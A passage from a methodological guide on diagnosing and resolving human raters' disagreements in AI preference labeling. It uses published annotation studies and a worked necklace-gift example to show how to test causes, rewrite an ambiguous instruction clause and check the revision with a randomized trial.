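Raters can also judge the reasons given for labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI* with 500 language-inference items that earlier raters had disagreed about. Four raters each gave every item one or more labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The first round took each rater about 26 hours and the second about 15.

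The researchers gave raters a chance to take back their labels, and counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Raters stood by 89 percent of their explanations. Removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5, so mistakes explained some of the variation, but much of it remained.

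Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels that raters reaffirmed, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other raters accepted. The second increase is less impressive than it looks, because deleting labels that the majority rejects is bound to raise agreement.

One item shows how error and reasonable interpretation can overlap. In its premise, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and its hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction because the price was in cents, not dollars, but later rejected that explanation. The researchers' rule makes the label an error, although two of the other three raters accepted the explanation.

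A rater who rejects their own earlier explanation may have made a mistake the first time, or may have been persuaded by someone else's explanation. Auditors can separate the two by asking raters to relabel the comparison before they see any reasons, and again afterwards.

In a preference audit, the raters should say whether each reason rests on a fair reading of the clause and whether they would choose the same response on that reading. If the rater who preferred the short necklace response concedes that "unnecessary" could refer to choosing a present, and says they would then prefer the long response, the disagreement points to unclear wording. If the rater already understood the clause that way and still prefers the short response, it points to a value difference. The test works only if raters wrote usable reasons.

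Language models can help decide which labels to send back first. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues had GPT-4 assess the explanations, 46 of the 100 labels it ranked as most doubtful counted as errors under the researchers' rule. Ranking by the other raters' judgments found 47, and a random selection would have found about 15.

### Letting raters discuss the split

Raters who discuss a disagreement can point out facts that others missed, correct misunderstandings and discover that they were applying different rules. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied which disagreements crowd workers could resolve through discussion, using one objective and one subjective text-classification task. Resolution depended on how strongly the workers first disagreed and why, and on how much and how well they discussed the case. A disagreement that remains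 after discussion may therefore reflect different values or just a poor discussion.

Discussion works very well when there is a right answer. *Cicero* (2018) trained workers to argue about a word-association task over several turns, and individual accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. An auditor could expect a similar improvement on the number theory comparison once someone explains that the Sieve of Eratosthenes lists only primes.

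The necklace raters could also reach agreement, but it would mean less because they might adopt the narrow reading only because its supporter argued longer, while the developer meant the broad one. Their discussion is more useful than the final vote. A remark like "Oh, I thought it meant the question itself" is evidence of unclear wording, while "I see, the list doesn't recommend any products" is evidence of rater error. If raters can state each other's position accurately and still choose differently, a value difference is more likely. After the discussion, raters should relabel privately and then judge a new comparison that depends on the same clause. If they have settled on the same reading, they should agree on the new comparison too.

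In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), Chen and Zhang turned the outcome of discussions into written guidelines for rating the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. For the tenth of items with the most disagreement, the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2 percent on word pairs and 11.2 percent on toxicity. Disagreement on these items would probably have fallen somewhat anyway because it was unusually high to begin with, so an auditor who copies the method should have a control group relabel them under the old instructions.

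Live discussion is hard to arrange because several raters have to be available at once. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (2025) instead uses a language model as a discussion partner for one rater at a time. This could help a rater spell out a vague reason. But the model may suggest readings that no rater had in mind, and a rater's agreement with one of them doesn't show that it caused the original disagreement.

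### Consulting an expert or supplying the facts

A comparison that is hard because it requires specialist knowledge becomes easy for someone who has that knowledge. If three mathematicians working separately choose the same response to the number theory question, the instructions probably determine the answer. If three jewelers disagree about the necklace comparison, a lack of knowledge about metals doesn't explain their disagreement.

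Agreement among experts doesn't show whether the original raters disagreed because the comparison was hard or because they made mistakes, since careful experts also avoid the slips that ordinary raters make. To find out, the auditor can randomly split new raters into two groups and give only one group a note with the missing fact. If raters agree with each other only in the group with the note, the comparison was hard. If they agree in both groups, the original raters were probably careless. The note should state the fact without judging the responses, for example "The Sieve of Eratosthenes lists prime numbers" rather than "Response A is wrong".

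Experts can also agree because they all read an ambiguous clause the same way. Jewelers often help people choose presents, so all three might take the broad reading for granted and prefer the long necklace response. The auditor would then record the comparison as hard but with a known answer, and miss the ambiguity. Experts should therefore state how they understood the clause, as raters do.

Chen and Zhang tested how additional context affects raters. They measured each rater's own uncertainty about an item separately from disagreement between raters. They call that uncertainty "ambiguity", but it concerns the item, not the instructions. Context reduced it by 21.4 percent for the most uncertain tenth of word pairs and by 25.7 percent for the most uncertain tenth of comments. When every item received context, however, disagreement between raters rose by 2.1 percent on word pairs and 3.5 percent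 on comments. This may be because people who understand an item better have more to disagree about. If raters still disagree after receiving the facts, the test is still useful because it rules out missing information as the cause.

### Fixing the reading

The most direct test of a suspected clause is to remove the choice between its readings. The auditor writes one explicit version for each reading and assigns raters at random to one of them or to the original. For the necklace clause, the versions could be:

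> Narrow: Detail is unnecessary if it does not help answer the question as asked.

> Broad: Detail is unnecessary if it does not help with the purpose behind the question.

Each rater sees only one version, and none should have worked with the original before, because people may keep applying a reading they already know. In this invented example, 50 raters judged the necklace comparison under each version.

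| Version of the clause | Chose the long response | Chose the short response | Share of opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 19 | 0.48 |
| Narrow | 3 | 47 | 0.12 |
| Broad | 46 | 4 | 0.15 |

Under the original clause, the 50 raters split 31 to 19, so 31 × 19 = 589 of their 1,225 pairs, or 48 percent, chose opposite responses. Disagreement falls sharply under both explicit versions, and the majority chooses the short response under one and the long response under the other. The choice therefore depends on how raters understand "unnecessary", which suggests that the wording caused the disagreement.

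The figures also allow an estimate of how common each reading was. The long response got 6 percent of the choices under the narrow version, 92 percent under the broad one and 62 percent under the original. If a share x of the original group held the narrow reading and everyone else the broad one, then

0.06x + 0.92(1 − x) = 0.62

and x is about 0.35. Roughly a third of the raters had been reading the clause narrowly, provided that nobody held some other reading.

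If the share of opposing pairs had instead stayed near 0.45 under both versions, with the same response in the lead, different readings of "unnecessary" would not explain the split. The cause could be a difference in values, a hard comparison or another clause. If disagreement drops with both versions but the majority still prefers the same response, raters may have overlooked the clause until the auditor spelled it out. If only the narrow version produces agreement, the broad one may need further definition, since people can disagree about what helps someone choose a present.

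This test can mislead because raters generally do as they are told. A clause that said "choose the shorter response" would produce near-perfect agreement regardless of why the raters had disagreed. Likewise, raters who all understood "unnecessary" broadly but differed in taste might set their tastes aside when given the narrow version. So even if new wording settles the split, the old wording may not have caused it. The original group's reasons can help identify the cause. If about 17 of the 50 describe the narrow reading and nearly all of those raters chose the short response, the wording was at fault. If nearly all 50 describe the broad reading and still split 31 to 19, the explicit versions merely suppressed a difference in values, which is the problem Aroyo and Welty warned about.

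One comparison with 150 raters makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it is a poor use of money. Thirty comparisons that depend on the clause, with five raters for each version, would take 450 labels and show whether the result holds beyond necklaces.

Real effects may be less clear-cut. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment that clarified the user's situation instead of a clause. Many prompts leave that situation unstated. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. Language models wrote about nine follow-up questions, with answers, for each such prompt. The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to judge pairs of responses with or without this context. Three people judged each of 100 examples for each of three pairs of models.

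Agreement here means the average share of judgments that match the majority, so a 2–1 vote already scores 67 percent. On the same responses, context raised agreement between people from 71 to 75 percent for one pair of models, from 66 to 71 for another and from 71 to 74 for the third, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Agreement between language models acting as judges rose by 8 to 11 points, and all of those increases were statistically significant. In all three pairs, context changed which model the language-model judges preferred overall, but not which one the human evaluators preferred overall.

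These results are only indirect evidence about instructions. The evaluators with context also had to check each response against every follow-up answer before choosing, so the checklist may explain some of the improvement. Still, the results suggest that extra information doesn't necessarily make people agree more, and that a test on language models could overstate how much a clarification will help human raters.

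### Why rare total disagreement proves little

Items rarely received five different labels in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, which suggests that most items retain partial consensus. It doesn't show that the wording was clear, because a clause with two readings usually produces only two labels. A developer who wants to save money therefore can't rely on this result in place of these tests.

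Three of the study's seven datasets have only two or three labels, so five annotators cannot all choose different ones, however bad the guidelines are. One of these three, about privacy and disease, has two labels and the lowest agreement of the seven, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39. The rate at which all five annotators differ does rule out widespread guessing in datasets with many labels, because five people guessing among 24 categories would all differ about 64 percent of the time.

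The researchers also claim that revising the guidelines after their pilot ensures that the remaining disagreements reflect genuine difficulty. But raters can't ask about a clause they haven't had to use. If a clause determines the label for 1 percent of items, a random pilot of 50 has a 60 percent chance of including none of those items, while the full dataset of 1,500 would include about 15.

### Combining the results

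This table shows the typical result of each test for each cause.

| Test | Unclear wording | Value difference | Rater error | Hard comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons | Raters explain the clause differently | Raters explain it alike but want different things | A reason doesn't fit the responses | Raters guess or couldn't check |
| Repeat the comparison | Labels mostly stay the same | Labels mostly stay the same | Labels move towards one response | Guesses change; false beliefs persist |
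| Judge the reasons | Raters accept both readings as fair | Raters share a reading and keep their choices | Raters reject their own reasons | Raters can't tell which reason is correct |
| Discuss the split | Raters discover that they applied different rules | Raters understand each other and still disagree | One side quickly withdraws | A fact settles it |
| Consult experts or supply facts | Experts may split; facts don't settle it | Experts may split; facts don't settle it | Experts agree; new raters agree without the fact | Experts agree; new raters agree only with the fact |
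| Fix the reading | Splits shrink and the majority changes with the reading | Splits remain, unless the text overrules raters' tastes | Similar mistakes under both readings | Splits remain under both readings |

Few comparisons need all six tests. An auditor can collect reasons for every comparison in the sample and show some comparisons to the same raters again to estimate how often they change their minds. Experts need to see only the comparisons in which a rater had trouble checking a claim. Assigning raters a single reading of a clause makes sense when several comparisons depend on that clause. When two tests point to different causes, the auditor should record both causes or enter "cannot tell".

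An auditor who tests a random sample of contested comparisons, say 100, and records the main cause of each can also see how much of the disagreement better wording could address.

| Main cause | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Unclear wording | 34 |
| Value difference | 29 |
| Rater error | 17 |
| Hard comparison | 12 |
| Cannot tell | 8 |

The 95 percent interval for the share due to wording is

0.34 ± 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 100) = 0.34 ± 0.093

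or about 25 to 43 percent. With 400 comparisons, the margin would shrink from about 9 points to 5. If raters split on 30 percent of all comparisons, unclear wording would affect about 10 percent of the whole dataset.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in identifying causes, which can matter more. If the tests detected 90 percent of the disagreements caused by wording but also misclassified 20 percent of the others as wording, the auditor would count the same 34 comparisons even if the true share were only 20 percent. To check for such mistakes, the auditor can fix the reading in some comparisons that the other tests attributed to values or error, as well as in those attributed to wording.

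The 34 comparisons also need sorting by clause. If 19 of them depend on "unnecessary detail" and the other 15 on eleven different clauses, rewriting one sentence could fix more than half of the wording problems in the sample.

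## Deciding what the instructions should say and writing it down

After testing why raters disagreed, an auditor has to choose a remedy. Rewording the instructions is the right remedy for only some of the comparisons they disagreed on. This table lists, for each cause, an action that addresses it and one that looks reasonable but doesn't.

| Cause | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Decide the intended answer and write it into the instructions | Take a majority vote |
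| Value difference | Choose between imposing a policy and keeping the split in the data | Define a word that raters already understand alike |
| Rater error | Train raters, give them more time or improve the interface | Make the clause longer |
| Hard comparison | Provide expertise or tools, or let raters decline to choose | Repeat that accuracy matters |

### What each cause calls for

Expanding the clause won't make a rater who skimmed the long necklace response read it more carefully. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that raters have to look back at their guidelines as they work, so they need enough time for each item and a well-designed interface. Displaying the relevant clause beside the two responses might help. Chen and Zhang cite earlier research on other remedies for error, including training,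 selecting raters for the task and keeping them attentive during long sessions, but warn that these don't remove disagreements that come from raters' backgrounds.

For a hard comparison, the developer can find raters with the necessary knowledge, or give ordinary raters a search engine or a program for running code. If neither is worth the cost, the form should offer "I can't judge" as well as a tie, so that raters don't have to guess.

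Some evidence suggests that matching the remedy to the cause helps. Chen and Zhang had raters mark a range of acceptable ratings for each word pair or online comment. A wide range meant that the rater was unsure, while ranges that barely overlapped meant that raters disagreed. The researchers then simulated adding context to the 10% of items with the most uncertainty and applying new guidelines to the 10% with the most disagreement. Average uncertainty and disagreement both fell, which had not happened when context was added to every item. However, the improvements weren't statistically significant, and each remedy was applied to only five of the 50 items in each task.

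### Imposing a policy or keeping the split

Value differences are the hardest to handle because the developer first has to decide whether they are a problem. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labeling. In prescriptive labeling, raters apply a single belief set out in the guidelines, whatever they personally think, while in descriptive labeling they give their own beliefs. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, and a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

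The wording of the question can make a comparison of AI responses prescriptive ("Which response better follows these instructions?") or descriptive ("Which response would you rather receive?"). If the form only asks which response is "better", some raters will apply the policy and others will follow their own tastes. Röttger and colleagues argue that datasets that don't specify which approach to take neither capture a range of beliefs nor encode one consistently.

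They also ran an experiment in which 60 raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
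| Control | The prescriptive question with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made a large difference to how much raters disagreed. The control group, which had only a short definition, disagreed about as much as the descriptive group, and there was no systematic difference in which posts raters disagreed about. This suggests that raters in the control group fell back on their own views. A developer who adds one sentence to the instructions may therefore wrongly believe that raters are applying a policy. The experiment doesn't show which part of the detailed guidelines helped.

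The best argument for settling a value difference by rule is that training will usually settle it anyway. If 60 percent of raters like long answers, a majority vote favors long answers for everyone, even though nobody has had to defend that choice. Röttger and colleagues note that people can review and challenge a belief once it is written down. A rule also makes later disagreements easier to interpret. In prescriptive labeling, a split means that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, whereas in descriptive labeling it may be a mistake or the information the developer wanted.

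But choosing one belief can exclude people who don't hold it, especially if they had no part in writing the guidelines. Rules also leave gaps that raters fill with their own judgment, and Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that racial bias in hate speech labels persists even when the instructions target it. For some differences, such as those over the refried beans recipes, a rule like "Prefer the poem with more invented words" might produce agreement, but it wouldn't identify the poem that people enjoy more.

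Keeping the split also has drawbacks. According to Röttger and colleagues, a representative picture of beliefs about each item takes dozens if not hundreds of raters. They mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. MultiPref has four raters per comparison, far fewer than the dozens they call for.

Rules make the most sense where an assistant has to treat everyone alike, as with refusals of dangerous requests, and the least where it could satisfy different users in different ways. Answer length falls in between, because a developer may want a sensible default even though users can ask for something shorter. A developer who wants to know both which response follows the policy and which one raters prefer should ask two questions about each comparison, since a single label can't reliably record both.

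### What reward models do with a split

Keeping a split in the data is useful only if the training method can learn from it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and evaluating them on 500 other comparisons from each dataset. One type of model, trained on combined scores, predicted each response's helpfulness on HelpSteer2's scale of 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and still differed by 1.22 points on contested comparisons. When each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it, the gap was 1.34 points, or 85 percent of the gap on agreed comparisons. When most raters had declared a tie, the gap was only 0.86 points.

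An assistant trained with such scores would therefore be pushed towards one response almost as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well reward models recognize disagreement. In this case, AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen comparison with strong disagreement as more contested than a randomly chosen one with high agreement. Guessing would score 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between scores as a sign of disagreement and got an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

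They then trained distributional reward models, which predict a spread of opinions instead of a single score. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The difference between the two predicted distributions gives the share of raters expected to choose each label: within 0.5 points of zero is a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and 1.5 or more is a significant one. Training adjusts the predictions to fit the labels that raters actually gave. The researchers identified contested comparisons by calculating

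|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ is a weight chosen on separate examples. The result is low when the means are close and the spreads are wide, which suggests disagreement. Another version, for HelpSteer2, predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 and looks for responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
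|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 0.16 improvement in AUROC over standard models, which matches the best distributional model on each dataset. Accuracy, or how often the model gave the higher score to the response that a rater preferred, stayed about the same or fell slightly. An AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 means that the model still gets the order wrong in more than a third of pairs. That may be good enough to choose comparisons for review, but it can't replace overlap labels.

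Distributional models also can't distinguish between the causes of rater disagreement, since they learn only from the labels. Developers should therefore fix unclear wording before they train a model to preserve disagreement.

Developers who impose a policy instead can find that evaluations penalize the assistant for following it. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge declared a winner in 73.8 percent of MultiPref's contested comparisons, about as often as in those where annotators agreed on a winner. They also examined the 50 prompts from the public benchmark WildBench that their own model rated as most divisive. For 21 of these prompts, some models had complied while others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the response that complied. An assistant that follows a strict refusal policy could therefore lose points unless the judge's instructions contain the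 same policy.

### Deciding cases before writing rules

If the wording is unclear, or the developer has chosen to impose a policy, someone must decide which answer is intended. Companies differ in who does this, but it helps to decide individual cases before drafting a general rule. The most direct evidence comes from *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, a study of labels for tutors' remarks in online mathematics lessons.

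Two education experts had spent six months on that project's codebook, its written instructions for choosing among 29 teaching moves and "none". They met weekly to compare labels, discuss disagreements and revise the text. After they had finished, the researchers went back to the earliest version and had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks that the experts had never seen. The models' disagreements then guided three ways of using the experts' time:

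- **Checking drafts:** a language model proposed revisions, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited them.
- **Answering questions:** a language model wrote six questions about each selected label, and then revised the codebook using the experts' written answers.
- **Labeling cases:** the experts labeled contested remarks and gave reasons, which a language model turned into revisions.

The six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 other remarks whose labels the experts had already agreed on. No human raters applied the codebooks in this test.

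| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 53.4% | – |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% | None |
| Model's drafts checked by experts, better variant | 53.7% | 53 minutes |
| Experts answered questions, best variant | 60.5% | 179 minutes |
| Experts labeled contested cases with reasons | 64.9% | 169 minutes |
| Experts' own six-month revision | 57.8% | About 300 hours on the whole project |

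The model alone could identify unclear boundaries but couldn't determine on which side the experts wanted a case to fall. Asking experts to check its drafts barely helped. Accuracy improved when the experts made the decisions themselves, particularly for the labels on which the models disagreed most. For those labels, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, was 0.30 with the initial codebook, 0.43 with the experts' own revision, and 0.57 after the experts labeled cases.

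The experts brought everything they had learned over six months to the shorter tasks, so these results don't mean that three hours can replace six months. They also labeled cases last, after checking drafts and answering questions, so practice may have helped. The comparison between answering questions and labeling cases is fairly balanced in the number of codebook entries each could change, with 25 for the best question-answering variant and 24 for the case-labeling method. However, the study covered only one project with two experts, and the models may have benefited from text that people would find harder to use. The 7-point lead over the experts' own revision therefore doesn't show that human raters would do better with the new codebook.

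*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* shows how well a model can revise instructions when it already has the right answers. The study compared models' labels of biomedical terms with a reference set. Using ten documents from each dataset, a model wrote a new rule for the most common type of mismatch, and the process kept a revision only if it improved agreement with the reference set. These revisions typically raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 on 100 other documents per dataset. The gains were statistically significant for Gemini on all three datasets but for DeepSeek on none. Giving the models the original human guidelines had helped much more in some cases, raising F1 by up to 0.27.

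In one run, the first new rule reduced missed mentions of a disease category from seven to one, but it also led the model to label phrases it should not have labeled. To limit such errors, the researchers had included correctly labeled cases in the prompt and instructed the model not to make changes that would reverse those labels. People who revise preference instructions could similarly keep a list of settled comparisons to consult while they write.

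For the necklace clause, the people responsible could each take ten comparisons that depend on what "unnecessary detail" means, choose a response and write down why. They should do this separately and without seeing the raters' votes, as the tutoring experts labeled cases without seeing the models' choices. If they disagree with each other, the developer doesn't yet have a policy to write down. In the tutoring project, the experts set aside cases they couldn't resolve and returned to them once the codebook had clearer guidance. A developer could do the same and leave the affected comparisons out of training in the meantime.

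### Rewriting the necklace clause

Suppose that the people responsible prefer the 356-word necklace response because someone buying a present needs help thinking about the recipient. However, they wouldn't reward the same number of words about how jewelers refine metals. The original clause doesn't convey this distinction:

> Prefer the more helpful response, and do not reward unnecessary detail.

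A revised version could read:

> 1. Prefer the response that helps the user more with the purpose behind the question.
>
> 2. Detail is unnecessary if it does not help with that purpose. Repetition is always unnecessary.
>
> 3. Accuracy comes before detail. If only one response contains an error that could mislead the user, prefer the other response.
>
> 4. Exception: if the user asks for a short answer, treat everything beyond that answer as unnecessary, unless leaving it out would mislead the user.
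>
> 5. If both responses help equally, prefer the one with less unnecessary detail. If they are still equal, mark a tie.

It also needs worked examples:

> **Example A.** The user asks, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One response is a 356-word list of things to consider, including style. The other is 53 words long and says that it depends on personal preference. Prefer the long response, because the list helps the user choose.

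> **Example B.** The user asks the same question. One response is 356 words long. It mostly explains how jewelers refine gold and silver, and ends by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. The other makes only that last point, in 53 words. Prefer the short response, because the explanation does not help the user choose a present.

Each part of the new text answers a different question that raters could have had.

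| Form | Where it appears | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Rule 2 | What must detail be necessary for? |
| Order of priority | Rule 3 | What if the more detailed response contains an error? |
| Exception | Rule 4 | What if the user wants a short answer? |
| Tie rule | Rule 5 | When may a rater decline to pick a winner? |
| Boundary examples | Examples A and B | Where does useful detail end? |

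The examples use the same question and the same word counts but have opposite intended answers. Raters who saw only Example A might conclude that they should prefer long responses, and raters who saw only Example B might conclude that they should prefer short ones. A response that repeated one sentence twenty times would be a poor boundary example, because raters already know that such a response isn't useful.

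The tutoring codebook used a similar layout, with an explanation of each label, clear examples, borderline cases that still qualified, similar cases that didn't, and clear non-examples. The experts had answered six questions from the model, which also make a good checklist for a draft. They covered what the label was mainly about, what had to be present, what looked similar but didn't count, how to tell the label from the one most like it, how to treat mixed cases, and what to do with unusual ones. For example, the necklace draft handles mixed cases badly because it doesn't explain how to judge a response with one useful paragraph and three irrelevant ones.

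The rules in the biomedical study have the form "if, then, except". The exception is meant to stop a model from applying a rule too widely. Rule 4 could read, "If the user asks for a short answer, then treat anything beyond that answer as unnecessary, except information whose absence would mislead the user." This form is less pleasant to read, but it makes a missing exception easier to notice.

A new definition can also move the ambiguity to another word. Raters who agree about "unnecessary" may now disagree about "purpose". Someone who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is could be planning a visit, settling a bet or doing homework. The writers could add, "If no further purpose is likely, assume that the user only wants the question answered." Raters would still have to judge what is likely, but they would know what to do when they can't think of a purpose.

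Chen and Zhang found that some guidelines raters wrote after discussing their disagreements were still ambiguous. One rule for comparing words was "Words part of a natural progression are more similar", which leaves raters to decide what counts as a natural progression. A rule for comments described "demeaning or condescending statements" as likely to be toxic, but people can disagree about what is condescending. Other rules were too narrow, such as one about statements that criticize policies rather than people. The guidelines helped with the most divisive items, but across all items, average disagreement and raters' own uncertainty both rose slightly, though neither change was statistically significant.

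### Choosing examples that teach the boundary

Pradhan and colleagues tested which examples help by having crowd workers answer yes-or-no questions about 40 images. Each of the three questions had two possible intended meanings, making six tasks. For example, "Is there a toy dog in this image?" could refer to a children's toy or to a small breed such as a Chihuahua. The instructions contained no examples, randomly chosen examples, ambiguous images with their intended answers, short concept labels such as "inanimate objects" with their intended answers, or both images and labels. Nine raters completed each condition. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

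| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Concept labels | Images and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: similar animals | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: inanimate objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
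| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Raters were more accurate with ambiguous images than with random examples in five of the six tasks, and more accurate with concept labels than with images in all six. Some of these differences are tiny and, with nine raters per condition, could easily be due to chance. The gains were largest where the intended meaning was unusual. When wolves and foxes counted as dogs, accuracy was 23 points higher with ambiguous images than with random examples, which did worse than no examples.

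Concept labels may have worked better because a single image leaves raters to guess which of its features matters. If the instructions mark a picture of a robot dog as "no", the reason could be that it is a robot, a toy or simply not alive. The label "Inanimate objects: no" makes the reason clear. Adding images to the labels improved accuracy in only two tasks and reduced it in the other four. These results suggest that an example in preference instructions should state the principle behind its answer, as the necklace examples do. Raters who see only that the long response was preferred may wrongly conclude that length was the reason. This is an inference from image labeling, though, and an example with two full responses might help raters in ways that a picture doesn't.

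Good examples also helped with related cases. In the task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, the ambiguous examples included a robot dog but no stuffed toys. Accuracy on stuffed toys still rose from 22 percent with random examples to 100 percent with ambiguous ones. On other ambiguous images that the examples didn't cover, accuracy fell from 82 to 76 percent. A few examples can therefore clarify similar cases, but they won't necessarily clarify every ambiguous case.

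The wolves and foxes themselves remained a problem in this task. Accuracy on similar animals was 15 percent with random examples and only 74 percent with concept labels. It seems likely that most raters recognized the animals but kept to the ordinary meaning of "dog". Pradhan and colleagues suggest instead that these images were difficult because raters needed to know the differences between species, but a rater who mistook a wolf for a dog would have given the intended answer. Instructions should therefore state explicitly when a clause departs from the ordinary meaning of a word.

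The study also supports the warning against settling ambiguous cases by vote. In the two tasks about similar animals, accuracy on ambiguous images with random examples was only about 42 percent, and the researchers report that the majority of the nine raters chose the wrong answer on them. In the other four tasks, accuracy on ambiguous images ranged from 72 to 94 percent. Majorities did poorly where the researchers wanted something raters wouldn't naturally assume, and a developer with an unusual policy can expect the same.

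These results measure how well examples resolve ambiguities that someone has already found. The researchers deliberately included ambiguous images in the test set, found some of them through the same search that supplied the examples, and chose the intended answers themselves. The improvement would probably be smaller on ordinary data, where fewer items are borderline.

### Asking raters where the gaps are

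People who write instructions often can't see other ways to read them, so Pradhan and colleagues asked crowd workers to search the internet for images that would make "Is there a dog in this image?" hard to answer. Fifteen workers each supplied one image without seeing the others' submissions, and 60 percent of the images were plausible examples. When another fifteen workers could see earlier submissions, the share rose to 93 percent. The number of examples that the researchers considered both distinct and useful rose only from four (27 percent) to five (33 percent).

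One worker submitted a Chihuahua labeled "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term means a small breed. That example inspired two of the six tasks. Another worker submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognized him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. A developer could similarly ask raters to write two responses that the necklace clause fails to separate. The people responsible for the instructions would then choose the intended answer and consider adding the case as an example.

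Some earlier designs bring raters in after labeling has begun. In Revolt (2017), as Pradhan and colleagues describe it, crowd workers labeled images, justified their labels where they disagreed, and then reviewed each other's explanations. The disagreements helped reveal unclear concepts, but asking for justifications alone didn't make the labels more accurate. Sprout (2018) set aside items with low agreement and sorted them by whether the current guidelines could resolve them. It used the resolvable items as difficult training examples and the rest to refine the guidelines. This sorting is similar to separating rater error from unclear wording in a preference audit.

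WingIt (2018) let workers ask questions of the people who commissioned the labels, either live or with a delay. This suits clauses that rarely matter, since a rater can ask about a comparison that no pilot included. But an answer sent only to the rater who asked would create a new difference between raters, so the developer should add it to the instructions and treat the result as a new version.

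## Checking whether the revised wording works

A revision that satisfies its writers can leave raters' choices unchanged or push raters towards an answer nobody wanted. The most reliable way to check for these problems is a randomized trial, which randomly assigns each rater the old or the new wording.

### Setting up the trial

A trial of the necklace clause would test whether the new text conveys the chosen reading. One group of raters would receive the original sentence about unnecessary detail, and the other the five rules and two examples that replaced it. Both groups should have the same pay, training and labeling form. The raters should be new to the project, as in the earlier test that settled the reading.

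Both groups label contested comparisons that depend on the clause. These must be comparisons the writers didn't use, because a rule written to settle a particular question will naturally settle it. The simplest safeguard is to set aside half of the contested comparisons for each clause before anyone starts writing. Both groups also label a random sample of ordinary comparisons to check whether the revision changed labels that were already fine.

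Before labeling begins, the people responsible for the instructions choose the intended answer to every comparison in the trial, without seeing any votes. They should pick the response they want to win. If they worked out the answers from the new rules instead, a clear rule with the wrong meaning would get a perfect score. If two of them choose separately and disagree, that comparison can't count for or against the revision, but the number of such comparisons is worth reporting.

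### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Testing the revised wording requires a control group, because agreement on the contested comparisons will almost certainly improve when annotators relabel them, even if the new wording is useless.

Comparisons selected because raters disagreed can show less disagreement when new raters label them, even if the instructions haven't changed. Suppose 80 percent of all raters would choose response A on each of 1,000 comparisons. If five raters label each comparison, about 256 comparisons will split 3–2. If five new raters then label those 256 under the same instructions, each comparison still has a 25.6 percent chance of a 3–2 vote, so only about 66 will split that way again. The rate of 3–2 votes falls from 100 percent to 25.6 percent, and the average share of rater pairs that disagree falls from 0.60 to 0.32.

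Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The auditor picked comparisons whose first five raters happened to disagree unusually often, so the next five will tend to disagree less. The same effect appears when a batch includes some comparisons on which raters are evenly divided. In the earlier example of 900 comparisons with an 80 percent majority and 100 with an even division, about 293 would split 3–2 the first time, and only about 98 of those, or a third, would do so again.

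A control group relabeled under the old wording corrects for regression to the mean, because its labels regress too. If 25.6 percent of the comparisons split 3–2 under the old wording and 15 percent under the new, the revision accounts for about 11 points of the 85-point drop.

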